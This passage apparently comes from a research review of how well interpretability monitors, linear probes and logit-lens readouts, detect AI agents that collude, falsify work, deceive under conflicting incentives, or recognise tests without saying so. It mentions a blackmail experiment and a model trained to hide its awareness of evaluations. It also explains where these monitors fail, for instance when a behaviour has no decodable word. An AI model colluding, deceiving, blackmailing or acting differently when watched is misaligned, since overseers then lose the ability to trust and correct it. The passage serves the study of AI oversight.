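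The two researchers also looked for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group, a method that requires no list of suspicious words. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The method's AUC averaged 0.921 over four models, compared with 0.745 for a list of words about collusion. It dropped to 0.519 in scenarios that gave the agents different roles and let the monitor observe each agent only once. Honest agents in those scenarios could share concepts just because their roles were related.

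A probe with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate when false alarms are kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained linear probes to detect agents that falsify things, and reached an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the dishonest runs. With a threshold that cut false alarms to 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent.

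The same problem affects attempts to detect whether a model recognises a test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calculates a score from the words "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. The researchers compared this score with flags from a natural-language autoencoder, which had marked 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The score distinguished flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. But even a 1 percent false-alarm rate over all positions would produce about 940 false alarms, nearly five times the number of flagged positions. Some of the autoencoder's flags may also be wrong.

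When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell, as it should, on all eleven sets of prompts, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. But the score only roughly separates tests from real use, since six of sixteen evaluations scored no higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude.

### A test with a built-in answer

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a better standard. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's state, using methods built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. These were the median AUCs over four sets of prompts, measured just before the model began to reason:

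| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| J-lens with Anthropic's word list | 0.531 |
| Best of 22 scores based on the J-lens | 0.717 |
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Best score from a question-answering oracle | 0.632 |

The last three figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the results. None of the methods was reliable, and on one set of prompts they all performed close to chance.

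The result has limited bearing on Anthropic's blackmail experiment because the trained model reacted mostly to exam-like questions. It produced the sign on 99.7 percent of questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, but on only 5 percent of the harmful requests in the safety test HarmBench. A model may recognise an exam question without representing it as "fake" or "fictional", words that better describe a staged blackmail plot. The study therefore shows that one word list can't detect every kind of test recognition, but it is weaker evidence about whether the list works for staged scenarios.

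### When no suspicious word appears

Training may have made the section-sign model harder to read with the J-lens. The lens finds what a model is disposed to say, and this model had learned not to talk about evaluations. Reflection training brought "ethical" into the readout by teaching a model to discuss ethics. Training a model not to discuss a topic could do the opposite, removing words from the readout while the model still acts on what they describe. Comparing the lens's scores before and after the training stage that suppressed talk of evaluations would test this. If the scores fell while the sign still appeared on the same prompts, developers who penalise a model for voicing its suspicions would also be weakening their own monitor.

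Anthropic's researchers give two more reasons why harmless decoded words don't prove that a model is safe. A well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the token directions, as line-wrapping does, and the key concept in a plan might have no single-token name. The researchers do not claim that monitoring decoded words is enough.

A lens's scores can also contain information that its words don't show. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the images. The full residual stream contained nearly all of these facts. The tuned lens's scores for just "yes" and "no", followed through the layers, still contained much of the information, such as what the sphere was made of, though the models may not have used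 it.

A missing word is more informative if the lens has shown it in the same model under other conditions. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies agents that give up their answer when the majority disagrees. In several open models, the premise behind the original answer could still be decoded after the agent had given in. In Llama, however, the premise was clear when the other agents agreed but mostly missing before the last layers when the agent had given in. The lens had shown the premise in Llama before the discussion, so a fault in the lens is unlikely, according to the study.

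Even this check can't rule out that training has changed what the model is disposed to say. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model to accept false claims marked with a tag, and uses the J-lens to test whether it still regards them as false. Words related to falsity appear when the original model reads such a claim, but not when the trained model does. The trained model may now believe the claims, or it may have learned not to comment on them, because the training also rewarded it for not citing the tag. A probe trained on other true and false statements could help distinguish the two. If the probe still classified the claims as false, the missing words would be poor evidence of belief.

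Auditors can choose which words to look for before they see the decoded output. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses 16 pairs of cases in which a customer either is or isn't entitled to something. It measures only the difference between the lens's scores for "yes" and "no", at fixed points in the text, under honest and deceptive instructions. This works because the researchers know what the model might be lying about. In an open-ended audit nobody knows that, and a list of words chosen beforehand will cover only the kinds of misconduct that someone has already thought of.
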